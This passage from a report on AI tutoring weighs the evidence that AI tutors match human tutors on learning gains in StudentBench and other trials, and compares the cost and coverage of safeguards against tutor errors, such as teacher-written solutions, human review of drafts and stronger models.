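A small study may miss a large difference between two groups, so failing to find one doesn't show that the groups are equal. To show equivalence, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would tolerate. They claim it only if the whole margin of error around the measured difference falls within that limit.

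Northcutt and colleagues set the limit at 0.25 standard deviations of the learning gains, or 4.09 percentage points in either direction.

| | AI gain minus human gain | 90% interval | Limits | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sections | −0.58 | −2.18 to 1.03 | ±4.09 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 0.88 | −1.80 to 3.56 | ±4.14 | Yes |
| Verbal | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | ±3.89 | No |

The limits are generous for a study of this kind. A gap of 4.09 points is only about one question on the test, but it is more than half of the 7.0 points that human tutoring added over the control videos, so an AI tutor could provide less than half the benefit of a human tutor and still fall within the limits. The measured interval is narrower, and at its lower end AI tutoring would provide about 30% less benefit than human tutoring.

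The comparison also relied on few human tutors, nine in each subject. Because some students shared a tutor or took part twice, 102 of the 140 human-tutored sessions formed a single connected group. The researchers accounted for these links, and the combined result held when they left out each tutor in turn or removed everyone who had taken part twice. A simpler analysis without adjustments for starting scores or test version did not establish equivalence in either subject.

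The combined result probably does show that AI tutoring was in the same range as human tutoring, but in verbal reasoning the evidence leans towards the human tutors. The second test came straight after the lesson, so it could not show how much either group remembered a month later.

### Disputed answers in place of an audit

StudentBench has two rough measures of accuracy but no count of false statements in the lessons, chats or answer keys. In one, experts compared pairs of lesson plans and judged, among other things, which had the more accurate problems, solutions and answer keys. These comparisons can rank the tutors, but even the best one might have made many errors.

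Students could also press a button to say they disagreed with the answer to a practice problem. They disputed 523 of 21,769 answers in mathematics (2.4%) and 120 of 23,694 in verbal reasoning (0.5%). The highest rate was about 11%, for GPT-5.4 mini in mathematics.

These figures could overstate or understate the error rate. A student may dispute a correct answer after making a mistake, or accept a false one without noticing. In the statistics study by Li and colleagues, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. The rate in verbal reasoning may also be low because students were less sure of their own answers there. Still, the disputes in mathematics probably reflect real differences in accuracy, because tutors whose examples the experts judged more accurate also received fewer disputes (correlation 0.90).

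Students tutored by GPT-5.4 mini improved by 13.0 points across both subjects, compared with 14.9 for human tutoring and 7.8 for the control group. The researchers found no significant difference in learning gains among the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects. Any errors GPT-5.4 mini made did not cancel out the benefit of an hour's tutoring. But the margin of error on each tutor's gain is about 2 points or more, so errors could have reduced its students' improvement by the equivalent of one test question without the study detecting it.

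Northcutt and colleagues have released the data, so experts could audit the answer keys. They could solve a random sample of the practice problems, count the wrong keys, and compare how much students learned when they received many wrong keys with how much they learned when they received few. The comparison would need to account for difficulty, since harder problems probably produce more wrong keys and also attract stronger students.

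### AI tools that course instructors designed

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial in which students learned more after their instructors adopted AI. Instructors designed their own AI tools to address problems in their classes, such as a need for explanations, guided practice or feedback outside teaching hours. Learning rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the level of the class, which would move a typical student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile.

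The researchers credit the instructors' knowledge of their courses and note that students' questions can show an instructor which explanations or prompts need revision. Those revisions could also remove errors, but the trial was too small to tell which kinds of AI tool worked best, so it can't show how much correctness contributed. The classes were mainly in applied science and technology.

### What each safeguard costs and misses

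When a teacher sets the problems, giving the tutor written solutions probably brings the most benefit for the effort. If writing the solution and common mistakes took 20 minutes per problem, the 57 problems in the Turkish trial would take 19 hours, regardless of how many students used them. The solutions help most with errors in which the tutor takes a wrong approach to the whole problem. These errors lowered practice scores the most.

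Solutions supplied by the teacher offer much less protection when a student asks about something else, such as a photographed problem from another book. A tutor may also reject a valid method because it differs from the supplied one, or misquote the student, as LearnLM did. If the teacher's solution is wrong, the tutor will probably repeat the mistake to every student.

Human review can catch all of these errors, as well as replies that are true but badly timed, but it is expensive. After the British trial, six tutors took part in a simulation in which six others played pupils. A session with a tutor working alone cost about £1.00. When LearnLM drafted the messages and a tutor reviewed them, the cost fell to £0.86, because the tutor could handle 3.5 conversations at once instead of 2.3. The model accounted for less than half a penny of the £0.86.

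At that price, finding one factual error would cost about £77. A typical session had about eight drafts, so at the known error rate a reviewer would find one error in roughly 90 sessions. The same money also paid for the changes to pace and tone, which may have helped pupils more than the five corrections did. However, reviewers have to be on duty whenever pupils want help, and a reviewer following several conversations may approve an error that sounds plausible. The trial did not measure how often that happened.

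Relying on a strong model costs little and covers any question a student asks. In StudentBench, an hour of tutoring cost from $0.07 with Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from Google, to $21.24 with GPT-5.5 Pro, while the researchers priced a human tutor at $75. The more expensive models did not produce clearly larger learning gains. They might make fewer errors, but nobody has counted them. The main weakness is that nobody else checks the model's work, so if it makes the same mistake in a lesson and in the answer key, only the student could notice.

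The safeguards work better together because they miss different errors. A school could supply solutions for its set problems, use a capable model for the conversation, and have teachers read a random sample of replies, with more from topics that have no prepared solutions. Reading 300 replies a month would reveal a tutor that was wrong once in 20 replies and give teachers examples to correct, though it wouldn't protect students who had already seen an error.
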